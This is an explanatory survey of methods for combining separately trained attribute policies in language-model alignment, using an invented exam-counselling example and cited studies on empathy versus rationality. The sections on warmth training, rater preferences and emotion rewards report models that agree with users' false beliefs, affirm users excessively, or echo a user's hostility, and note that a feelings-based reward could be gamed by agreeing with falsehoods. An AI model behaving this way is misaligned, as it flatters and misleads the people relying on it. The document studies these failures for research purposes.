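# Combining separately trained attribute policies in multi-objective alignment of language models

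## What is being combined: policies, rewards and trade-offs

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model to show several qualities in its replies at once. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, developers train it further to make its replies helpful, harmless, concise or whatever else the application needs. For a conversation with someone in distress, a developer may want replies that are both empathetic and rational, but training hard for one of these qualities can weaken the other. Developers can train a separate copy of the model for each quality and then combine the copies, or they can train a single model for all the qualities from the start.

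### Policies, rewards and specialists

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take in a given situation. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) use the term for tasks as different as controlling a wind farm and releasing water from a reservoir. With a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply, so the model is the policy. We write π(y | x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with reply y. The model normally draws its reply at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce quite different replies.

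An attribute is a quality wanted in replies, such as empathy, and a reward is a number that scores how well a reply shows it. The reward may come from a model trained for scoring, a fixed rule such as a length limit, or a judge, which is usually another language model with grading instructions. A specialist is a policy trained for one attribute or domain, starting from a base model that all the specialists share.

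Suppose a user writes that failing an exam proves they are worthless, and the model has only three possible replies. The first only offers comfort. The second analyses the claim, pointing out that one exam is poor evidence about a person's worth. The third acknowledges how much the failure hurts and then examines whether the claim is true. The scores below are invented, but they are enough to show how the methods work and where they fail.

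| Reply | Empathy | Rationality | Equal-weight sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Analysis only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Acknowledge, then test | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Acknowledge, then test (weaker version) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

### Training against a reference model

The standard recipe for training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the policy then learns by trial and error to write replies that earn high reward. Left to itself, this last step tends to go wrong. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and a policy that chases its score can drift into text where the score means little, or settle on one high-scoring answer for everything. Developers therefore penalise the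 policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective in the form that most of the literature uses:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own replies. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over replies is from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over replies generated by the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

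This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β):

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The formula holds because, for a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten in terms of π_r as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π = π_r maximizes the objective.

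In this example, the reference model gives each of the replies in the first three rows of the table a probability of one third, and training rewards only empathy. With β at 0.5, the resulting empathy specialist gives the comforting reply 57% of the time, the mixed reply 31% and the analysis 12%. With β at 0.1, it gives the comforting reply 95% of the time and the analysis almost never. The rationality specialist has the same percentages, with the comforting reply and the analysis swapped. The formula also shows that training cannot produce a reply to which the reference model gives zero probability, however high its reward.

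Developers can't compute Z(x) directly for real models, which have far too many possible replies, so they have to approximate the solution indirectly. Two methods for doing this recur in the work on combining specialists.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each a prompt with two replies, one of which a person or a judge has marked as better. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the empathy scores above are read as such rewards, comfort would beat analysis in about 69% of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution formula to express the reward as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term, which contains Z(x), cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, leaving an ordinary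 classification loss. Training raises the preferred reply's log-ratio relative to the rejected reply's, with larger steps on pairs that the current policy has in the wrong order. DPO needs the same data as RLHF but no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as the reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with. The rearranged formula also lets anyone with a specialist and its reference model compute the reward that the specialist implicitly maximises, up to the prompt-only term.

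Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of replies from the policy for each prompt. Training then makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If the group were the three replies above and the reward were empathy, the average would be 0.53, so the comfort reply would become much more likely, the mixed reply slightly more likely, and the analysis reply less likely. Implementations also rescale these differences, which causes a separate problem when there are several rewards. GRPO needs one number per reply, so *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trains a reward model that scores each reply on several alignment axes, then combines the scores into one.

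### Turning several scores into one

Scalarisation combines several rewards into one, usually as a weighted sum. The developer picks non-negative weights that add up to one, multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) states the general objective for language models as the weighted sum of the expected rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is the objective above with a composite reward in place of a single one, so the same solution applies.

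With equal weights, the mixed reply scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5. The mixed reply scores highest as long as the weight on empathy stays between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, one of the one-sided replies scores higher. With equal weights, β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three replies equal probability, the trained policy gives the mixed reply 58% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time.

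It is hard to choose weights that produce the intended trade-off. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who fixes the weights in advance is guessing at the behaviour they will produce and making a decision that belongs to the people affected. Doubling the weight on an objective need not double how much of it appears in the outcome. Kim and colleagues give an example from a language model with one reward for quality and another for safety. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as the model with all its weight on safety. A noticeably different answer appeared at roughly (0.70, 0.30).

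### The Pareto front and what a weighted sum misses

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. There is then no reason to choose the dominated option, whatever the weights. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing dominates, so improving one attribute of an option on the front always means giving up some of another. All three of the original replies are on it. In practice, nobody knows the true front for a language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that it has to be defined relative to a training procedure, as the best trade-offs that procedure can reach.

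Choosing the option with the highest weighted sum always gives a point on the Pareto front if all weights are above zero. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that if another option were better on one objective and no worse on the rest, it would have a higher sum and would have been chosen instead. This guarantee may not hold if a weight is zero, because the sum then ignores improvements on that objective. An option can also be on the Pareto front and still lose under every possible weighting.

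Lower the mixed reply to (0.45, 0.45), as in the last row of the table. It is still on the front, since comfort is worse on rationality and analysis is worse on empathy. Now let w be the weight on empathy and 1 − w the weight on rationality:

- comfort only scores 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w
- analysis only scores 0.1w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.8w
- the mixed reply scores 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

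The first two always add up to 1, so the larger of them is never below 0.5. The mixed reply always scores 0.45, so it is never the highest for any w. On a graph with empathy on one axis and rationality on the other, it lies just inside the straight line between comfort and analysis, and maximising a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge. The points it can select are called "supported". In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, for policies that always take one fixed action in each situation, maximising a weighted sum may fail to find every policy on the front, whatever the weights.

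Near the tipping point, a small change in the weights can also switch the selected policy completely. In the lowered example, a weight on empathy of 0.49 selects pure analysis and 0.51 selects pure comfort. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes the same abrupt switching in reinforcement learning more generally.

Other scalarisations do select the lowered mixed reply. The simplest picks the reply whose lower score is highest. That lower score is 0.45 for the mixed reply and 0.1 for both the comfort and analysis replies. The Tchebycheff rule, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, is more flexible. It measures how far each reply falls short of the best available score on each attribute, multiplies each shortfall by that attribute's weight, and picks the reply whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best score on either attribute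 here is 0.9, so the mixed reply falls short by 0.45 on both, while each one-sided reply falls short by 0.8 on its weak side. The mixed reply wins for any weight on empathy between 0.36 and 0.64, and a user who cares much more about one attribute can still get the one-sided reply. Qiu and colleagues show that varying the weights in this rule reaches the whole front, including the parts that a weighted sum misses.

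Rules of this kind already exist for language models. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) treat generation as a game in which one player picks the weights that give the policy its lowest overall reward and the other adjusts the policy in response. The worst weighting puts all the weight on the lowest reward, so the second player ends up raising the minimum. They report better worst-case rewards than the methods they compared against, with up to ten objectives. *MATO* (2026) uses a milder rule that raises the weight of any attribute neglected in the text so far while keeping the weights near the user's original choice.

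How much this limit matters depends on whether the objectives conflict and on the KL penalty. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches for good versions of the software that surrounds an AI agent, uses the Tchebycheff rule because of this limit, but adds that the rule's guarantee matters only when the objectives really do trade off. In its own runs on the benchmark SecRepoBench, the front held two candidates in the early rounds, but by the last round one candidate was best on both objectives. The KL penalty can also keep a reply likely despite its lower reward. If the reference model gives the lowered mixed reply half of its probability and each of the others a quarter, then with equal weights and β at 0.1 the mixed reply is still the most likely of the three, at 38%, because its higher reference probability outweighs its lower reward. With a small enough β, it would no longer be the most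 likely.

### Balance on average and balance in each reply

So far each option has been a single reply, but a policy can also choose between replies at random, and this changes the front. A policy that gives pure comfort or pure analysis with equal probability has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the lowered mixed reply on both attributes. The mixed reply is therefore not on the front when options are judged by their average scores.

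Part of the literature presents weighted sums as sufficient because randomising between actions makes the set of attainable average scores convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can then reach every policy on the front. *Panacea* (2024), which trains one language model to adapt to any weighting, also assumes convexity in its proof that a weighted sum recovers the full front. But a weighted sum can reach a policy without being able to select it. With equal weights, the coin-tossing policy scores 0.5, as do pure comfort, pure analysis and every other mixture of the two, so the weighted sum cannot favour one over another. It also never gives a reason to randomise. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) notes that a random policy's weighted score is an average of the scores of its separate actions, so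 some fixed action always does at least as well.

The coin-tossing policy looks balanced in a table of averages, yet no user ever receives a balanced reply. Half of them get sympathy with no help in thinking, and the other half get an argument. Hayes and colleagues separate two ways of judging a policy that bear on this. One takes the average score on each attribute first and then applies the user's preferences to those averages (scalarised expected returns). The other applies the preferences to each outcome and averages afterwards (expected scalarised returns). If the preference is a weighted sum, the two agree. If the preference is for the lower of the two scores to be high, they give opposite verdicts:

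| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each reply's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between comfort and analysis | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always the lowered mixed reply | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Which of them is right depends on who bears the result. In Hayes and colleagues' example, someone who commutes every day and has a relaxed employer can offset late days with early ones. A patient, however, usually gets one course of treatment and would probably object to a medicine picked at random. A distressed person reading a single reply is much more like the patient. A rule that maximises the lower score favours the balanced reply only if it is applied to individual replies. Applied to averages, it still ranks the coin toss first, so replacing the weighted sum with this rule is not enough by itself.

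Ordinary training can unintentionally produce something close to the coin toss, because the solution of the KL-regularised objective always spreads probability over replies. With the lowered mixed reply, equal weights, β at 0.1 and the even-handed reference model, the trained policy gives comfort 38% of the time, analysis 38% and the mixed reply 23%. Both of its average scores are 0.49, yet more than three quarters of its replies are one-sided. An evaluation that reports only mean empathy and mean rationality over a set of prompts would miss this. To detect it, evaluators have to score both attributes on the same reply and count how many replies do well on both.

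### Four places to combine objectives

Developers can combine several objectives at four points, the first of which is the training signal. In joint training, they scalarise the rewards or mix the training data and train one policy on the result, so they need no specialists. The balance is fixed before training starts, however, so a developer who wants to offer many balances needs a separate run for each, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out.

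The other three start from specialists. Developers can average the specialists' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (also called weights, but unrelated to the weights in a weighted sum). Rame and colleagues describe this as interpolating the networks, rather than the rewards as in joint training. Averaging takes one training run per reward, and developers can choose the balance afterwards. They can also leave the specialists unchanged and combine their next-token probabilities while generating the reply. They typically multiply these probabilities, since exp(reward/β) turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. The last option is distillation, which trains a new student model to reproduce what the specialists do, so that only the student has to run after training.

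## Whether empathy and rationality conflict

In the invented exam example, the comforting reply scores worst on rationality, but real comforting replies may not. If a model can learn to comfort people and question their beliefs at the same time, a developer has much less reason to train a specialist for each.

### Comforting a person and questioning a belief

Counsellors show empathy by recognising what a person feels and telling them that the feeling makes sense, which they call validation. Validating a feeling does not require agreeing with the conclusion the person draws from it. For example, a counsellor can agree that failing an exam hurts without agreeing that it makes the student worthless.

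Rationality means examining the client's conclusion and planning what to change, which is the core of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) explains that CBT traces distress to a person's immediate interpretation of an event rather than to the event itself. The counsellor first asks questions to bring out this "automatic thought", which may differ from the problem the client describes, and then helps the client test and revise it.

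Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, list eight common thinking errors, called cognitive distortions. One is labelling, in which someone judges their whole character by a mistake, as the student does. Experts annotated 2,499 counselling dialogues for the study, and emotional reasoning was the most common distortion, with 36.9% of the labels. Someone who reasons this way treats a feeling as proof of a fact, such as concluding that they are in danger because they feel scared. Careless validation can make this worse, because agreeing with the feeling can sound like agreeing with the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues argue that comfort alone rarely frees people from such thoughts, although they recommend listening when the distortion is mild.

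### Where a conflict can arise

Empathy and rationality may conflict in the reply itself, because space is limited and even a gentle challenge to a belief may feel less supportive than agreement. If no possible reply to the student did well on both attributes, no training method could produce one, and the developer could only choose how to balance the two.

The conflict may instead lie in the judgements of the people who rate replies. Suppose the mixed reply is best for the student but raters prefer one that only comforts. A reward model fitted to their ratings will score the comforting reply higher. A policy trained on that reward will learn to comfort, so the developer needs a better reward.

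A conflict can also arise in the parameter updates. The same parameters produce every reply, so a training step that makes the model more empathetic can change how it reasons. Let g_E and g_R be the gradients of the empathy and rationality rewards, the directions in parameter space that raise each reward fastest. A small step of size η along g_E changes the rationality reward by roughly η(g_E · g_R). When that product is negative, the step lowers the rationality reward, even if there is a reply that is good on both and that raters prefer. Training specialists separately avoids this conflict at first, but combining them can bring it back.

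### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the result. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 500 questions each about general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories.

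The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added sentences to the questions in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model or stated a false belief. Some of these additions widened the gap:

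| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

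Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on whether warmth itself caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Training Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style had effects ranging from a 3-point increase in errors to a 13-point decrease. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, also made models less accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

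These results are only indirect evidence about rationality, because answering trivia differs from counselling. The false-belief test is the closest to counselling, because a counsellor also has to avoid endorsing a client's mistaken conclusion. The researchers found early signs that warm models were also too quick to affirm users who asked for personal advice.

The way the training data was made helps locate the conflict. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite replies, with instructions to validate feelings while keeping every factual detail. The models therefore learned from replies meant to be warmer than the originals and just as accurate, and the researchers checked a sample of 50. The models became more agreeable even though such replies are clearly possible for these questions and no rater rewarded agreement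 during this training.

A warm system prompt has a similar effect without changing any parameters, so the models probably linked warmth with agreement before the fine-tuning began. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this link may have come from training text, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, and from earlier training in which raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that nine of thirteen models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, meaning they agreed more readily with the user whether or not the user was right. However, models were generally less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none.

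*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth makes models less reliable. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either warm replies or ChatGPT's original ones. Training on the original, neutral replies did about as much damage as warm training, or more. On Llama-3.1-8B, both cut accuracy on the misconceptions test by 9 points, while neutral training cut maths accuracy by 14 points and warm training raised it by 2. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to the mismatch between long, casual training conversations and the single questions in the tests.

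The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues did not try cold training on Llama-8b, the one model that had lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues used only small models and nearly ten times as many conversations, so general forgetting may have hidden a smaller effect of tone. Their sycophancy test could also show little further harm, because the original Llama model resisted the user's view in only 3.7% of cases.

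Shi and colleagues then trained on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test tasks. One version was warm throughout, and the other adapted its tone to the task: direct for maths, firm with users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared. But on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the warm version scored 9 to 23 points below the original on all three models, and below the adaptive version each time. Both versions answered the same prompts, so the difference comes from the tone or from accompanying changes in content.

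Adapting the tone to the task recovered some honesty but gave up some empathy, so a smaller trade-off remained. Shi and colleagues scored empathy in six ways on three models, and the warm-trained version scored higher than both the original and the adaptive version in 17 of the 18 comparisons. They also found losses in factual recall and honesty in a single preliminary run of reinforcement learning for empathy.

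### What raters and emotion scores reward

Raters can create a conflict between empathy and rationality by favoring replies that agree with the user. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes research in which replies that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and a test in which eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test result is consistent with training that rewarded agreement, but it does not prove that ratings caused the difference.

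However, a reward based on how the user feels does not necessarily favour agreement. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in conversations with a simulated user, a language model playing a person with a hidden need. After each conversation, a verifier scored the simulated user's emotion to give the reward.

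In one test conversation, the user was a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner belittled her work. Her emotion score started at 40 out of 100. A policy trained with the emotion reward in the ordinary way joined in her attacks on her partner, and she grew angrier and left with a score of 10. The policy trained with Wei and colleagues' method identified that she felt her effort and her identity as an artist had gone unseen. It reframed the conflict around these and helped her reflect, and her score rose to 98. The model without this training gave generic relationship advice, and her score ended at 45.

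Wei and colleagues trained both policies with the same reward, base model, simulator and amount of training, but changed the practice conversations for one of them. They varied how open, upset and trusting the simulated user was, and gave more practice to the combinations in which the policy succeeded about half the time. The conversation in which the ordinary policy echoed the user's hostility ended with a very low score, so that policy had failed to learn what the reward favoured. A person rating only its first sympathetic reply might have missed the problem.

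This single conversation was chosen as an illustration and exaggerates the usual difference. Across 100 test scenarios, the average final emotion score was 54 for the base model, 72 with ordinary training, and 79 with the new method. The reward also doesn't depend on why a user feels better, so the policy would score just as high if it cheered the user up by agreeing with something false.

### Empathy first, analysis later

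A counsellor could also emphasise different attributes at different points in a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone may first need reassurance, then help in understanding the problem, and later advice on what to do. A reward with fixed weights does not account for this change. Their method, CARE, sets new weights at every turn of the conversation.

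CARE divides support into three parts, which are affective empathy (recognising and validating feelings), cognitive empathy (understanding how the user sees the situation and helping to reframe it) and proactive empathy (strengthening the user's ability to act). By these definitions, much of what a CBT counsellor does counts as a kind of empathy. At each turn, a rubric generator model reads the conversation, writes grading criteria for each part and assigns each part a weight. A judge model scores possible replies on those criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of the parts' average scores. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards. In the exam example, lowering the weight on empathy from 0.7 to 0.4 would make the mixed reply score highest instead of the comforting one.

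Huang and colleagues trained the generator on 1,500 example rubrics made from annotated support conversations, then on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. They replaced the reward in an existing training method with the CARE reward. Three judge models compared the resulting policy with MICA, the strongest earlier method on most of the tests. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter base model. SentientBench and EMPA test support in conversations, and EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis of transcripts.

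| Judge | SentientBench, MICA → CARE | EQBench3, MICA → CARE | EMPA, MICA → CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 → 91.4 | 51.5 → 55.9 | 52.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 83.5 → 98.9 | 51.9 → 59.6 | 28.1 → 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5 → 96.5 | 35.1 → 37.7 | 25.4 → 38.4 |

CARE improved every score, but the size of the gain on EMPA depended heavily on the judge. Fifteen people with psychology-related backgrounds also chose between replies without knowing which model wrote them. They picked CARE 51.5% of the time, and MICA and the method with its original reward about 24% each.

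Both the changing weights and the criteria written for each turn contributed to this result. When Huang and colleagues fixed all three weights at one third but kept the criteria written for each turn, the SentientBench score fell from 91.4 to 64.2. When they kept the changing weights but used the same criteria throughout, it fell to 41.6.

The evidence for a shift from comfort to analysis is weaker. The final generator gave affective empathy the most weight early on, but cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. The policy's training conversations lasted only eight turns, so little of its training covered the turns after this change. Before the generator was trained on human comparisons, it gave cognitive empathy the most weight throughout. It may have learned from the comparisons that comfort should come first, or it may have picked up the raters' liking for comfort, and the results fit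 either explanation.

Huang and colleagues also found no general loss in coding, mathematics or instruction following. This is weak evidence about whether the policy endorses false beliefs, because the models in the warmth study mostly kept their general abilities but became more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

### Technique and interpersonal skill in the same session

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard tool for assessing CBT sessions, scores interpersonal skill and technique separately, and a good session is meant to have both. Lee and colleagues used the scale to test whether a model could improve on both together.

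STEPPER is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,425 generated counselling dialogues. In these dialogues, the counsellor first uncovers the client's automatic thought and then follows a plan of five to seven steps to change it. DPO then refined the model, using replies preferred for their empathy, clarity and consistency with the plan. GPT-4o played 324 clients and scored the sessions from 0 to 6. The last column shows a measure that Lee and colleagues added to the scale.

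| Counsellor | Interpersonal skill | Choice of strategy | Coverage of automatic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 2.58 | 2.49 |
| STEPPER without planning | 5.64 | 3.15 | 4.08 |
| STEPPER | 5.81 | 4.69 | 5.36 |
| STEPPER after DPO | 5.85 | 4.75 | 5.22 |

STEPPER improved greatly on technique without losing interpersonal skill, but interpersonal scores were close to the maximum for every model, so the test could not show much further improvement. DPO slightly raised interpersonal skill and slightly lowered coverage of automatic thoughts. This hints at a trade-off, though it may be too small to matter.

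The simulated clients' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show a clearer drawback. STEPPER after DPO caused more discomfort with its interventions than GPT-4o did (1.71 versus 1.48), but it also gave more emotional relief (3.30 versus 3.00) and caused less emotional deterioration (1.44 versus 1.70). Questioning a belief may make a client uncomfortable at the time and still leave them feeling better by the end.

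Three experts then compared STEPPER with other models in 150 dialogues. Their overall preferences were more closely associated with guidance, strategy and specificity than with interpersonal skill. Lee and colleagues conclude that carrying out the therapy well matters more than emotional empathy alone. The weaker link with interpersonal skill may partly reflect how little the models differed in it, which gave the experts little reason to prefer one over another on that basis. The experts were also reading transcripts of simulated sessions, and only research with patients can establish how much a counsellor's empathy contributes to recovery.

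### Telling a conflict in the task from one in the reward

A policy can gain empathy and lose rationality even if the task does not force a choice between them. To show that the task does force this choice, researchers would need evidence that no reply can be strong on both attributes. They could ask experienced therapists to write the best replies they can to the same prompts, and add many replies sampled from different models. One group of experts would score how well each reply validates the person's feelings, and another would independently score how well it examines the person's belief. If even the best replies gained on one score only by losing on the other, and new writers could do no better, the conflict would come from the task itself.

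If some replies did well on both empathy and rationality, the researchers could check how the reward ranks them. If it ranks them below replies that only comfort, the reward is at fault. If it ranks them first but the trained policy still rarely writes them, the problem is in training or in a reference model that makes such replies too unlikely.

The warmth study passes the first part of this test for factual questions, since its training data contained replies meant to be both warm and accurate. Counselling is harder to judge because a reply that feels unsupportive now may help later. The discomfort that STEPPER caused would count as a conflict if experts scored only the current reply, but perhaps not if they scored the client's state at the end of the session. To show a conflict that matters to treatment, researchers would have to vary validation and challenge separately with real clients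 and measure whether more of one reduces the lasting benefit of the other.

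## Training one policy on all objectives at once

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer without scoring accuracy during training, and the models became less accurate. Joint training scores both, so if a policy becomes more comforting by agreeing with a false belief, a lower rationality reward offsets its higher empathy reward while it is still learning.

### The case for joint training

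In the exam example with β at 0.1, a policy trained on the equal-weight sum writes the mixed reply 58% of the time, while each specialist writes it only about 5% of the time. The difference can grow in real training because reinforcement learning only strengthens replies that the policy samples. A specialist that has almost stopped writing mixed replies has little chance to improve them, while a jointly trained policy keeps writing and improving them.

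Joint training also computes the gradients of all the rewards at the same parameters, so developers can detect conflicts between them at each step and adjust the update. It needs no later combining step, so developers don't have to repair damage from one.

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared joint training with parameter averaging at equal training time. They trained one policy on two rewards for two passes through the prompts. They also trained a specialist on each reward for one pass, then averaged the two specialists' parameters. The tasks were dialogue, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and summarization, with rewards for overall quality and factual consistency. The averaged specialists reached the highest score on each separate reward, but the joint policy had better trade-offs between the two,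 which Gupta and colleagues attribute to each specialist doing poorly on the reward it had not trained on. These scores came from the same reward models used in training, although a separate language model acting as judge also preferred the joint policy. A developer who wants to maximize one attribute could still do better with a specialist.

### Normalising each reward before adding them

With GRPO and several rewards, developers usually add the rewards first. They then compute each reply's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

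advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread, however large the original differences were. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this loses with groups of two replies and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose one reward is for validating the student's feelings and the other for questioning the belief:

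| Total rewards of the two replies | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

A reply that both validates and questions, compared with one that does neither, should teach the policy more than a reply that does only one of them. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) normalises each reward k within the group before adding:

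A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

A reward adds nothing to A if the two replies tie on it; otherwise it adds 0.71 for the higher-scoring reply and subtracts 0.71 for the other. As a last step, GDPO normalises A over the whole training batch so that updates do not grow as developers add rewards. The table leaves out this step.

GDPO still cannot distinguish between replies in some cases. Liu and colleagues give the example of three replies that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three replies zero advantage. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. This is true of each reward alone, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. If two replies only comfort and the third only analyses, neither method favours any of them until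 the policy happens to write a reply that does both.

Graded scores show the benefit better. The three original exam replies have totals of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and GRPO gives the mixed reply an advantage of 1.15. If the mixed reply's scores fall to (0.45, 0.45), its total is 0.9 and its advantage is −1.15, so a modest drop in quality reverses the sign of the advantage and leaves it just as large. GDPO's values for the mixed reply, before the batch step, are 0.33 with the original scores and −0.17 with the lowered ones. These smaller values reflect how close the totals are, but the lowered reply still gets a negative value because GDPO also adds rewards.

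In Liu and colleagues' tests on tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases. With GRPO, the figures were 30.2% and 76.3%. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

They also trained models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On the competition test AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO. Better normalisation therefore recovered some of the accuracy lost to the length limit, and nearly all of it for the smaller model.

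Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for GDPO in *ORPG*, where they used GDPO and GRPO as baselines. Averaged over three datasets, GDPO scored 5.17 on helpfulness and 6.44 on harmlessness, while GRPO scored 5.11 and 6.41.

### Adding a second objective to DPO

DPO learns from preference pairs, but pairs labelled for empathy contain no judgement of rationality. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add the missing objective with a method called multi-objective DPO (MODPO). Suppose people have marked the more empathetic reply in each pair, and a separate reward model r_R scores rationality. If π is the best policy for the weighted sum of the two rewards, the solution formula from RLHF gives:

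w_E r_E(x, y) + w_R r_R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Solving this for r_E gives the empathy reward in terms of the policy and the rationality reward. Now take the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻, and write ℓ(y) for log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Subtracting one empathy reward from the other cancels Z(x), as in DPO:

r_E(x, y⁺) − r_E(x, y⁻) = (β/w_E)[ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻)] − (w_R/w_E)[r_R(x, y⁺) − r_R(x, y⁻)]

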